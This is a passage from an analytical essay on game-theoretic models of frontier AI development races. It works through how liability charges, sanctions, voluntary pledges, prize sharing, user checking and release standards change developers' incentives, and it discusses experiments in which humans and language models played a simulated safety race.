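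The values of *k* in different rows are not directly comparable, so we compare what an Unsafe developer pays when it has half of the market. That payment must be 1.4 under every shape to make the developer switch to Safe while its rival is Unsafe. To keep a developer from leaving Safe while its rival is Safe, the payment must be 1.4 if the charge is flat, 1.17 if it is linear and 0.97 if it is quadratic. A convex charge can therefore be set lower and still keep a safe industry safe. Convexity does not lower the payment needed to convert an industry that is already racing, because each developer there has only half of the market and so pays only the half-market amount.

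A bigger speed advantage makes this worse. If *s* is 3 instead of 1.5, Unsafe gains 2 per round and takes three quarters of the market from a Safe rival. Under the quadratic charge, the threshold against a Safe rival falls from 3.89 to 3.56, because a developer that switches to Unsafe now pays the charge on a much larger market share. The threshold against an Unsafe rival rises from 5.6 to 8.

A literature search found no published race model with an explicitly non-linear liability charge. The evidence for the widening gap therefore comes only from this small example, which assumes a fixed market size and exactly two developers.

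### Two stable outcomes

When the quadratic charge has *k* = 4.5, which lies between the thresholds, a developer does best by copying its rival. If the rival is Safe, the developer earns 1.0 by being Safe and 2.4 − 1.62 = 0.78 by being Unsafe. If the rival is Unsafe, the developer earns 0.6 by being Safe and 2.0 − 1.125 = 0.875 by being Unsafe. The same charge therefore gives two developers no reason to switch, whether both are Safe or both are Unsafe.

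A legislature that introduced this charge when developers were already racing might see no change and conclude that charges don't work. Raising *k* above 5.6 would make each developer switch to Safe regardless of what the other did. Once both were Safe, the legislature could lower *k* to anything above 3.89 and neither would have a reason to go back. Setting a date for everyone to start being careful might also get them to switch, without the higher charge, if each company believed the others would be careful from then on.

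A developer does better by being Safe only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be Safe too. The threshold for that probability depends on *k*, and is 91% when *k* = 4 and 27% when *k* = 5.

Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice for someone who thinks the rival is equally likely to do either thing. Safe is risk-dominant when the sum of its two payoffs is larger than the sum for Unsafe:

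1.0 + 0.6 > (2.4 − 0.36*k*) + (2.0 − 0.25*k*).

When *k* is above 2.8/0.61 = 4.59, Safe is the better choice for a developer that doesn't know what its rival will do. At *k* = 4.5, all-Safe is stable, but Unsafe is still slightly better for such a developer. For the linear charge, the threshold is 2.55.

### What careful developers pay, and what they gain

So far, only Unsafe developers have paid the charge. This is roughly how a negligence rule works when courts apply it without error. Under strict liability, a careful developer also pays if it causes an accident.

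Suppose a Safe developer is a fifth as likely to cause an accident as an Unsafe one with the same market share, so its expected charge is 0.2*kq*². Against a Safe rival, it has half of the market and pays 0.05*k*, whereas it would pay 0.36*k* if it were Unsafe. The difference is 0.31*k*, which exceeds 1.4 once *k* is above 4.52. Against an Unsafe rival, a Safe developer has 0.4 of the market and pays 0.032*k*, while an Unsafe one pays 0.25*k*, so *k* has to be above 6.42. The threshold for risk dominance rises from 4.59 to 5.30. All three thresholds are between 14% and 17% higher than when Safe developers pay no charge, because the difference between what Safe and Unsafe developers pay is smaller. The increase would be larger if precautions were less effective.

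Customers can also punish an Unsafe developer. *To regulate or not* includes a probability that, in any given round, people find out that a developer is Unsafe and stop using its product for that round. If its rival is still in good standing, the rival gets the whole market. Suppose this probability is one half and there are no other penalties. Against an Unsafe rival, Safe earns 1.8, because the rival's customers come over half of the time, and Unsafe earns 1.5. Against a Safe rival, Safe earns 1.0 and Unsafe earns 1.2. Each developer therefore earns more by doing the opposite of its rival, and the stable outcome is one Safe developer and one Unsafe developer.

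A developer does better by choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival when the probability of exposure is above 43%, and against a Safe rival when it is above 58%. Exposure is therefore most effective in an industry where everyone is racing, which is where a charge on market share is least effective. A law requiring developers to publish their safety failures could help where a liability charge is weakest, but only if customers cared enough to leave. Customers who suffer none of the harm may not care enough to do so.

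### How strategies spread by imitation

A developer in these examples works out its best reply, whereas developers in the published models mostly copy each other. Those models belong to evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to study how behaviours spread through animal populations.

A typical model has 100 developers that meet in pairs and earn the payoffs in the table, or a version of them. From time to time one developer compares itself with another and may adopt the other's strategy. If the other earns *d* more, the probability of copying is

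1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*βd*</sup>),

where *β* measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. For a difference of 1.4, a developer copies with a probability of 80% if *β* is 1 and 53% if *β* is 0.1, which is close to tossing a coin. Very occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random.

Because these experiments are rare, nearly all developers follow the same strategy most of the time. The model calculates how likely a lone experimenter's strategy is to spread to everyone, and from that the share of time the population spends all Safe or all Unsafe. If Safe is risk-dominant, a lone Safe developer is more likely to convert a large Unsafe population than a lone Unsafe developer is to convert a large Safe one. Under the quadratic charge, the population would therefore spend most of its time Unsafe at *k* = 4.5 and most of it Safe at *k* = 4.7, even though both outcomes are stable at both values.

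That result applies to the very long run. A population can stay in the less favoured state for a long time, and a legislature cares about the next few years. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, and they can imitate the strategies that earn the most only if they can see which those are. They may know their rivals' revenue fairly well but hardly anything about their safety work. Risk dominance is therefore a useful guide to which outcome is more fragile, but not a forecast of which will occur.

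### Sanctions and over-regulation

The published races have two features that the payoff table leaves out. The developer that finishes first wins a large prize, and an Unsafe winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. *To regulate or not* calls the probability of that setback *p*<sub>r</sub>. When the prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, the results depend almost entirely on *p*<sub>r</sub> and the speed advantage *s*.

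Two Unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two Safe ones, but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>, where *p*<sub>r</sub> is the probability of a setback. On average, they do better than two Safe developers if *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) is above 1. If *s* is 1.5, that means a setback probability below 33%. Developers who imitate one another end up Safe only if the probability is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they end up Unsafe even though they would all be better off Safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps only there. The zone grows with more than two developers, because at least one of them is more likely to be Unsafe and win.

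When the risk of a setback is below 33%, they think regulation does damage, since Unsafe developers reach the prize sooner and rarely suffer for it. But "social welfare" in the model is the average payoff of the developers, and the setback hits the developer that took the risk or, in some versions, the other developers in the race. An AI system that lets criminals empty a million bank accounts can be very profitable for its developer. If the harm falls on outsiders, the range of risks in which Unsafe is best for everyone must be smaller than in the model, and there may be no such range. The argument about over-regulation is stronger when developers pay for the harm they do, because the setback then includes harm to others.

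*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* adds developers that are always Safe and slow down any rival that was Unsafe in the previous round, though this also slows them down. They might do so by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Liability differs from these sanctions because it takes money from a developer instead of slowing it down.

The effect of a sanction depends on how much it slows each developer. Suppose an Unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 and a Safe one at 1. If the sanction slows the Unsafe developer by 1 and the Safe one by 0.3, their speeds become 0.5 and 0.7, so the Safe developer wins the race. Other developers copy it, and unsafe development becomes rare even when the risk of a setback is low. The researchers call this over-regulation. If the sanction slows both developers by 1, the Safe one stops and the Unsafe one still wins, although more slowly.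 Strong sanctions can still reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender, because if both developers stop, neither can win the prize.

The paper also reports that its results stay the same if an Unsafe developer sometimes loses all of its earnings for a round. That loss is small next to the prize, which in the paper's examples is worth more than 4,000 rounds of an Unsafe developer's earnings. A fine of 1.4 per round would therefore change behaviour in the small game but probably not in this race. To change behaviour in the race, a charge would have to apply to the prize or delay the developer.

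### Rewards and voluntary commitments

The same paper studies Safe developers that speed up other Safe developers at a cost to themselves, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. Let the reward add *s*<sub>β</sub> to the other's speed and cost the giver *s*<sub>α</sub>. For developers that give such rewards, Safe becomes risk-dominant when

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − (1 + *s*<sub>β</sub> − *s*<sub>α</sub>)/(3*s*).

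A reward that adds 3 and costs 1.5 lowers the required setback probability from 78% to 44%, but a reward that costs as much as it adds has no effect.

Safe developers that give rewards die out after helping to displace Unsafe ones, because Safe developers that accept help and give none are faster. Unsafe developers can then return, and the cycle starts again. Sanctions suppress unsafe development better in most of the dilemma zone, except when rewards are expensive and very effective. But rewards do not cause over-regulation, because they do not change an Unsafe developer's speed. The researchers conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. That ranking also depends on how they measure welfare. If outsiders suffer most of the harm, too little regulation may do far more damage than too much, and uncertainty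 about the risk then favours sanctions.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a rule meant to work without knowledge of the risk. Before a race, each developer can pledge to be Safe, and the pledge binds only if both make it. Only developers that break the pledge are sanctioned, so one that refuses to pledge may be Unsafe without penalty.

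In simulations, developers that refuse the pledge and take risks dominate when the setback probability is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the dominant developers pledge, keep the pledge if the other side also makes it, and punish cheats. Against a developer that refuses the pledge, they also choose Unsafe. This threat matters at least as much as the sanction, because a reckless developer no longer races against slow opponents. When the setback probability is high, most developers are Safe without any pledge. If sanctions are weak relative to their cost, some developers pledge and cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanctions.

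Han and colleagues note that ordinary contracts could enforce such pledges. The scheme suits cases where developers bear the risks they take. If the victims are outsiders, a developer could avoid the penalty by making no pledge, and the scheme would then not protect them. Illinois's SB 3444 also builds on a developer's own safety commitments, but it rewards them, since publishing a protocol helps free the developer from liability, whereas a pledge in the model exposes it to a penalty that others do not face.

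### Users who check

In these races, users divide themselves between the developers by speed. *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users choose whether to adopt a product and how often to check that it was safe. Trust in this model means checking less often. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the user can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or adopt it and check every time. Other users check less often after three safe rounds, or mostly stop checking after three unsafe ones.

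A developer earns 4 per round when the user adopts its product. Being safe costs 0.5, and being unsafe brings a flat penalty for each round of use. If users always adopt, the developer compares only the penalty with the cost of safety, so safety is the better strategy when the penalty is above 0.5. This threshold is lower than in the two-developer race because the developer has no rival that could take its customers, which is also why damages were enough in Shavell's model.

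If users check whether developers are safe, even a tiny penalty is enough to make safe development the better strategy. An unsafe developer sells to these users once and then loses them, so with a penalty of 0.1 it averages 0.39 per round, while a safe developer earns 3.5. But checking lowers a user's payoff and seems pointless once every developer is safe, so users stop doing it. With a penalty of only 0.1, unsafe development then becomes profitable again.

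Bashir and colleagues simulated this with the penalty at 0.1. When checking cost little, developers became safe and stayed safe. When each check cost 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe periods. When each check cost 1, a quarter of what a safe product is worth to the user, nearly all users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology. In another version, where simulated users and developers learned by trial and error, safe development persisted at somewhat higher checking costs because some users kept trying strategies that involved checks.

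The equations have three stable long-run outcomes: safe products that everyone uses, unsafe products that everyone uses, and unsafe products that nobody uses. The first is stable whenever the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. But if unsafe products harm their users, the third is also stable, however large the penalty, because a developer without customers neither pays the penalty nor earns anything from being safe. The paper's conclusion that penalties and easy checking are both necessary is therefore a little too strong. A sufficient penalty can sustain safety by itself, and checking makes the industry more likely to become safe. Neither protects bystanders much, since users in the model check only for harm to themselves.

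### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which people recruited online played a version of this race. Each person played a company competing against one other. The researchers recruited 471 people and used the choices of 338 in their main analysis.

The table shows the four payoffs per round. A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its whole payoff, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk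 of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group. The losing company kept its earnings however often it had chosen Unsafe.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be Safe more often when the maximum was 0.9 than when it was 0.6, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict how often they were Unsafe either.

The researchers added the group with a maximum of 0.1 later. The signs of the test statistics and regression estimates suggest that unsafe choices were more common in that group, although one figure caption in the paper states the opposite. The difference was small to moderate. People may therefore have reacted when risk rose from slight to substantial, but not when it rose from substantial to severe.

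The rules can explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, which is the expected length, and the rival is always Safe. A company that is also always Safe earns 9 from the rounds and half of the prize, for a total of 59. If it is Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize and earns 10.4 from the rounds, and its setback probability is only a ninth of the maximum. Its expected total is then about 103 if the maximum is 0.6 and about 99 if the maximum is 0.9, so a sensible player has little reason to react to the higher maximum. A rival that retaliates would change these totals, but the first Unsafe choice would still add only a small risk of a setback. Liability can fail in the same way if a company's expected charge barely rises with each precaution it skips.

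Some evolutionary models predict a much sharper response. With the settings that Fernández Domingos and Han use as a reference, their model predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at a maximum of 0.6 and almost none at 0.9. It comes closer to the human data only when imitation barely depends on earnings. This is a reason not to read too much into thresholds with two decimal places, including 4.59, because real choices are noisier and the change at a threshold is likely to be gradual.

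The strongest pattern in the data was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The researchers looked for this only after their predictions had failed, and the two players in a race influence each other over many rounds, so the figure doesn't establish that one Unsafe choice causes another. It is consistent with carelessness spreading between competitors.

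The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people reckless is weak. In the regressions that let the effect of position vary with the previous choices, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were further ahead chose it more often, and simpler regressions had the same sign for all players. Even a clear effect of falling behind could be explained without fear. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and gain an extra 1.4 a round without risk.

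### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race 60 times each and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average. Individual humans varied from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe, while most of the models each stayed within a narrow range.

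The best predictor of choices also differed between models. It was the level of risk for two Gemini models, the opponent's last move for Claude Sonnet 5 and the humans, and the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano.

The apparent effect of falling behind depended on the model and the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last. When one sentence in the prompt described the company's imaginary executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, to 63% in the lead and 50% in last place. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

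Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changes the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. These scores are weak evidence about the Claude models, because Qwen was not one of the seven models and is much weaker than several of them. But they show that a model can choose Safe or Unsafe in the right format without having weighed the consequences. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory, and the findings are better evidence of how the models play than of how companies behave.

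The human experiment also has limits as evidence about companies. Participants saw each other's choices after every round, along with an exact figure for the accumulated risk. A frontier developer sees its rival's releases but has to guess what precautions the rival took. If people respond mainly to what they see a competitor do, companies may respond to rumours that a rival is rushing, or assume that it is. Companies also have lawyers and finance departments that can calculate what a charge will cost, which should make them more responsive to it than someone playing online for a few minutes. But participants could not hurt anyone outside the game, so the experiment does not show how much conscience or concern for reputation would restrain a real developer.

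Neither study varied a liability schedule. A direct test would remove the prize and the setback, keep the four payoffs, and charge each Unsafe player *kq*² per round. The arithmetic predicts that nearly everyone ends up Unsafe with *k* = 3 and Safe with *k* = 6. With *k* = 4.5, some pairs should settle on Safe and others on Unsafe, depending on how they began. If pairs at 4.5 reached the same outcome however they began, the two stable outcomes would matter less for policy than the theory suggests.

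## Races in which the first to deploy takes the prize

In the two-developer game, a faster rival takes some of the market, but both developers keep earning. The second developer may lose far more if the first system to reach some level of ability wins nearly all the customers, or gives its owner a lasting scientific or military lead. A developer may then engage in what economists call preemption, deploying a system it considers unready because otherwise a rival will deploy first.

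When a rival could release first, full damages may not be enough to make a developer wait. Suppose the first developer to release wins a prize worth $10bn (the figures are invented). Releasing today does $4bn of expected harm to outsiders. Another year of testing would cut the harm to $1bn, but the delay would reduce the value of the prize to $9bn. A developer that pays for all the harm and has no rival makes $6bn by releasing today and $8bn by waiting, so it waits. If an equally good rival is also waiting, each has an even chance of the prize, so the expected gain from waiting falls to $4bn, while releasing today still makes $6bn. The charge for releasing today would have to exceed $6bn, or 1.5 times the expected harm, to make the developer prefer waiting.

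### Two players and a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026; first appeared December 2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies preemption to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the mental work that people do. The paper uses real options theory, which treats an investment as a choice between acting now and keeping the right to act later. Under that theory, uncertainty usually favours waiting. Tan argues that it no longer does when a failure hurts everyone, including those who waited.

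The model has two players. Tan calls them sovereign agents and has the United States and China chiefly in mind, though much of the argument is about firms. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost *I* that it cannot recover. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The leader therefore expects

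(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The probability *π* rises with the time spent on safety research, but each player takes *π* as given when deciding. In a winner-takes-all race, *S* is zero.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *I* = $10bn, *D* = $100bn and *π* = 80%. If the system is worth $30bn, the leader expects $24bn from success, minus $20bn for a possible catastrophe and $10bn in costs, which is a loss of $6bn. The follower expects to lose $20bn, so a developer expects to lose less by deploying than by letting its rival deploy.

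| Who decides | Deploys when *V* exceeds (with *S* = 0) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A player racing a rival | *I*/*π* | $12.5bn |
| A player with no rival, counting its own damage | (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π* | $37.5bn |
| A planner, counting both players' damage | (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π* | $62.5bn |

Between the first two thresholds, $12.5bn and $37.5bn, a racing player deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The damage *D* does not appear in the first threshold because it is the same in the leader's and the follower's payoffs and cancels when a player compares them. If a catastrophe does twice the damage, the racing threshold stays at $12.5bn, so players are no more careful, but the upper end of the range rises to $62.5bn.

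Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike survives. The damage falls on the side that strikes first, and the threshold for striking rises with that damage. In the AGI example, the racing threshold would likewise be $37.5bn if a catastrophe hurt only the leader.

Players who think their own systems are safer than their rivals' have even more reason to deploy early. If a player believes its own system would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 75%, deploying first appears to reduce its expected loss by 5% of *D*, so a larger *D* gives it more reason to deploy sooner. Its threshold falls from $12.5bn to $6.25bn.

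The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Each would then get zero, a better result for both when *V* is $30bn. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one player holds back, its rival will deploy. The rest of the model depends on this assumption, which is also its most doubtful one.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Suppose the leader must pay a charge *C* if its system turns out unsafe, and the follower's payoff stays as it was. With *S* = 0, a player is indifferent between leading and following when

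*πV* − (1 − *π*)(*D* + *C*) − *I* = −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The two terms in *D* cancel as before, which leaves

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*C*)/*π*.

The planner's threshold is (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. The two are equal when *C* = 2*D*, which is $200bn in the example.

A charge of *D* is too small. It adds the rival's share of the catastrophe to the leader's own, but the leader's own share gives it no reason to hold back, because it would suffer the same loss if it were the follower. The charge has to make up for this as well as cover the rival's loss.

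The charge in Tan's rule, 2*D*, is the total damage when there are only two victims, so the rule does not mean "charge double the damage". Tan does not extend the rule to bystanders, but if they lost a further $10,000bn, the same algebra would give a charge of $10,200bn, and a developer that compensated only the bystanders would pay about 2% too little. This suggests that for a catastrophe in which most of the victims are outsiders, ordinary compensation would be close to the right charge, if anyone could collect it.

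The result also depends on who receives the money. Tan leaves the follower's payoff unchanged, as if the charge went to the state. If the leader instead paid the follower $100bn in compensation, a catastrophe would leave the leader $200bn worse off while the follower would lose nothing overall, so a charge of *D* would be enough. Tan does not consider this case either. Damages paid to a rival could therefore discourage racing more than a fine of the same size, provided the rival survives to collect them.

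A charge of 2*D* stops every deployment that would make the two players worse off together. Tan's claim that it eliminates the suicide region is true only in this sense, because the charge also raises the value at which the leader breaks even, to $87.5bn in the example. A racing leader therefore still deploys at an expected loss to itself when the value is between $62.5bn and $87.5bn. That loss need not be a loss to society, because the charge is a payment from one party to another and the players' joint gain is positive.

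### Smaller charges and a shared prize

Nobody could post $200bn in collateral for a $62.5bn project, and the *D* that Tan has in mind is the cost of global ruin. Tan accepts that collateral of 2*D* would exceed the balance sheet of any company or state, and that no legal system would survive an existential catastrophe to collect anything more. The result therefore indicates the direction of a charge's effect, and a smaller charge still raises the racing threshold. It applies best to disasters that society survives, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

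The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. With no charge, the racing threshold becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), and it reaches the planner's threshold when

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

In the example that share is 40%. The table applies Tan's formulas to several combinations, using the same invented figures.

| Charge if the system is unsafe | Follower's share of the prize | Racing threshold |
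|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $12.5bn |
| $50bn | 0% | $25bn |
| $100bn | 0% | $37.5bn |
| $200bn | 0% | $62.5bn |
| $0 | 20% | $20.8bn |
| $0 | 40% | $62.5bn |
| $100bn | 20% | $62.5bn |

Combining half the charge with half the sharing of the prize has the same effect as using either in full. Tan recommends using both, because a charge makes unsafe deployment more expensive and a shared prize makes developers less afraid of losing the race.

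One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) had already studied the idea in a simpler race, where firms give up safety for speed, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

One weakness of prize sharing, which the table does not show, is that a fixed share does not adjust as the technology gets safer. If *π* rises to 99%, the planner in the example would deploy at about $12.1bn. A leader facing a $200bn charge would deploy at the same figure, since it is now unlikely to have to pay the charge. A 40% share delays deployment until about $50.5bn. Tan defends erring on the side of delay because delay forgoes a finite benefit, while haste risks ruin. That defence is strong when *π* is 80% but much weaker when the system is nearly certain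 to be safe.

The second weakness is enforcement. Tan sets *S* near zero because the winner will dominate its rival economically and militarily, but a winner that powerful could also refuse to share. Collateral avoids this problem because the leader hands it over before deploying. In Tan's proposal, an independent custodian or a catastrophe bond would hold the money, and the leader would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

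That trigger does not match the equations, in which the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. If the leader always loses its collateral when it deploys without certification, the amount needed is 2(1 − *π*)*D*, or $40bn in the example, for the same reason a tax that is always charged can replace a small chance of enormous damages. This correction, which is not in the paper, makes the scheme look more affordable. However, a regulator would need an estimate of *π* and authority over both players. Such a regulator might exist for two companies in one country, but none exists for the United States and China.

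### Stopping bad releases and stopping early ones

Although Tan's model belongs to real-options theory, it leaves out the value of waiting. The planner deploys as soon as the joint value is positive, even if another year of safety research would be worth more. The 2*D* charge therefore prevents deployments that do more harm than good but still allows many that happen too early.

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) studies when it is best to release a model. The paper is a preliminary draft and has not been peer reviewed. Two firms each develop a model that becomes better and less harmful to society over time. The first to release gets a fixed share of the market, more than half, however short its lead. Because of this assumption, each firm can gain a block of customers by releasing slightly before the other, so both keep moving their release dates earlier until releasing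 a poor model first is no more profitable than releasing a good one second.

Qi splits the loss to society into two parts. The first arises because developers ignore harm to outsiders, as even a monopolist would. The second arises from preemption, where developers deploy early to beat their rivals. A tax equal to the marginal harm corrects only the first, so Qi concludes that a minimum quality standard is also needed.

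A numerical example based on Qi's formulas shows how large the second part can be. The inputs and calculation are not Qi's. Suppose quality climbs toward its maximum at a rate of 1 a year, the discount rate is 10%, the first firm gets 60% of the market, and harm has a weight of 1. A single firm that ignored the harm would release after 29 months, and the best time for society would be 32 months. Two racing firms release after about 9 months, or about 14 if each pays for all the harm its release does. Delaying the first release to 32 months would take a charge of about 45 times the harm, and the second firm would then wait about four years.

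Such a multiplier would be absurd as law, which is a reason to prefer Qi's minimum standard. Qi proves that the right standard achieves the best outcome without any tax. A charge is still useful if the regulator does not know the right standard, because it gives a firm some reason to do more than the rule requires.

In Qi's model, a compulsory wait before release makes matters worse if firms have to stop development when they submit their AI models. Firms then submit earlier, and the public gets a less finished model on the same date. Schemes like Tan's certificate could have this effect if certification is slow, but a certificate that unsafe models fail would at least also serve as a safety standard.

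### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also separates preemption from uncounted harm. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future earnings of all three.

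Gan measures the pressure to hurry as the reduction in cumulative hazard that a lab requires before it will accept a month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of danger added up over the takeoff period, and a total of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. Racing labs accept a month of delay only if it lowers that total by about 0.083. Impatience, the ordinary preference for earlier profits, accounts for 0.0025 of that. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only the third of the danger that it bears itself, and not the share that falls on the other two labs. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

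| What the labs take into account | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, as things stand | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab bears all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan models no liability charge, but the second row resembles one because each lab acts as if it owed the others for the danger it creates. If so, a charge would cut the risk by more than half but still leave it over five times as high as under the common rule. By the same formula, each lab would have to count its own danger about 11 times over to choose the coordinated pace by itself. That multiple is less far-fetched than Qi's 45, because Gan counts only the labs' losses, and a developer also liable to the public might easily face 11 times as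 much.

The contest's large role follows partly from how Gan sets up the model. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, takes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario, and attributes to the contest whatever impatience and shared danger cannot explain. Labs would race in the same way if they simply thought the danger was smaller. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 25%, the contest's share of the extra risk falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the forces. Charges look better in that case because more of the problem is harm that labs don't count, which charges can correct.

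Labs in the model also offset part of any added precaution by racing faster. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the share spent on research rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. A charge that a developer can avoid by spending a set amount on safety might therefore achieve less than one that depends on the level of risk.

In the same model, if only one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. A charge that applied to only one of three leading labs would probably have a similarly limited effect.

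### The number of firms and what they can spend

More competitors make the race worse in Gan's calibration, where the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that each firm has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool toward speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda gave the same reason as Tan's cancellation when she told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competes, so it may as well try to win.

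Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it increases or reduces the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, the extra resources can make development safer because there is enough for both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain over simply taxing or restricting the resources they use.

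Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results have two implications for liability charges, though they draw neither in their abstract or in the interview. In a small industry, a large deposit or a flat levy could raise the risk by taking money that firms might have spent on safety. A charge that only unsafe firms pay is less likely to do so. In a crowded race, a flat levy may drive some firms out, which would give the rest less reason to rush. This supports having fewer firms, but it is a rather poor argument for levies because a levy would remove the poorest firms, which may not be the most reckless.

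### Firms that hold back without a charge

In Tan's model, players decide once, and a player gains nothing by holding back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while each watches the other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

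Both firms thus have something to lose and can protect it by slowing down together. Whether they do depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an effective disaster rate. In one of their examples, when that rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, racing is the only equilibrium among the main strategies they compare. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1.0, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

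A high enough disaster rate therefore restrains these firms. The players in Tan's race also share the loss from a disaster, but it restrains neither of them, because a player that holds back hands the deployment to its rival. When the leader among these firms pauses, it lowers the danger at once, because the danger depends on the most capable system. A rival that catches up then has the same profits to protect.

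Fudenberg and Koh include no liability charge, but they note that restraint would be easier if firms counted any of society's losses. A charge would make firms count some of those losses, so it might not need to equal the harm. In the example with a rate of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up, a difference of about 1.5%. A modest charge for disasters might reverse that choice, provided the firm could still pay after its profits had ended. The charge would have to grow with the business, because the profits at stake grow with capability and a fixed sum would deter less over time. These points about a charge are inferences from the model, which the paper does not prove.

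Restraint also requires that firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about the model. At low disaster rates, restraint fails whatever the delay, and at high rates it survives any delay. At rates in between, it survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Placing outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay. Tan is less optimistic about such monitoring, finding that it calms a race while both players are far from AGI, but that a player that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. Which prediction holds depends on whether the player that falls behind can still catch up.

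## Harm larger than a firm can pay

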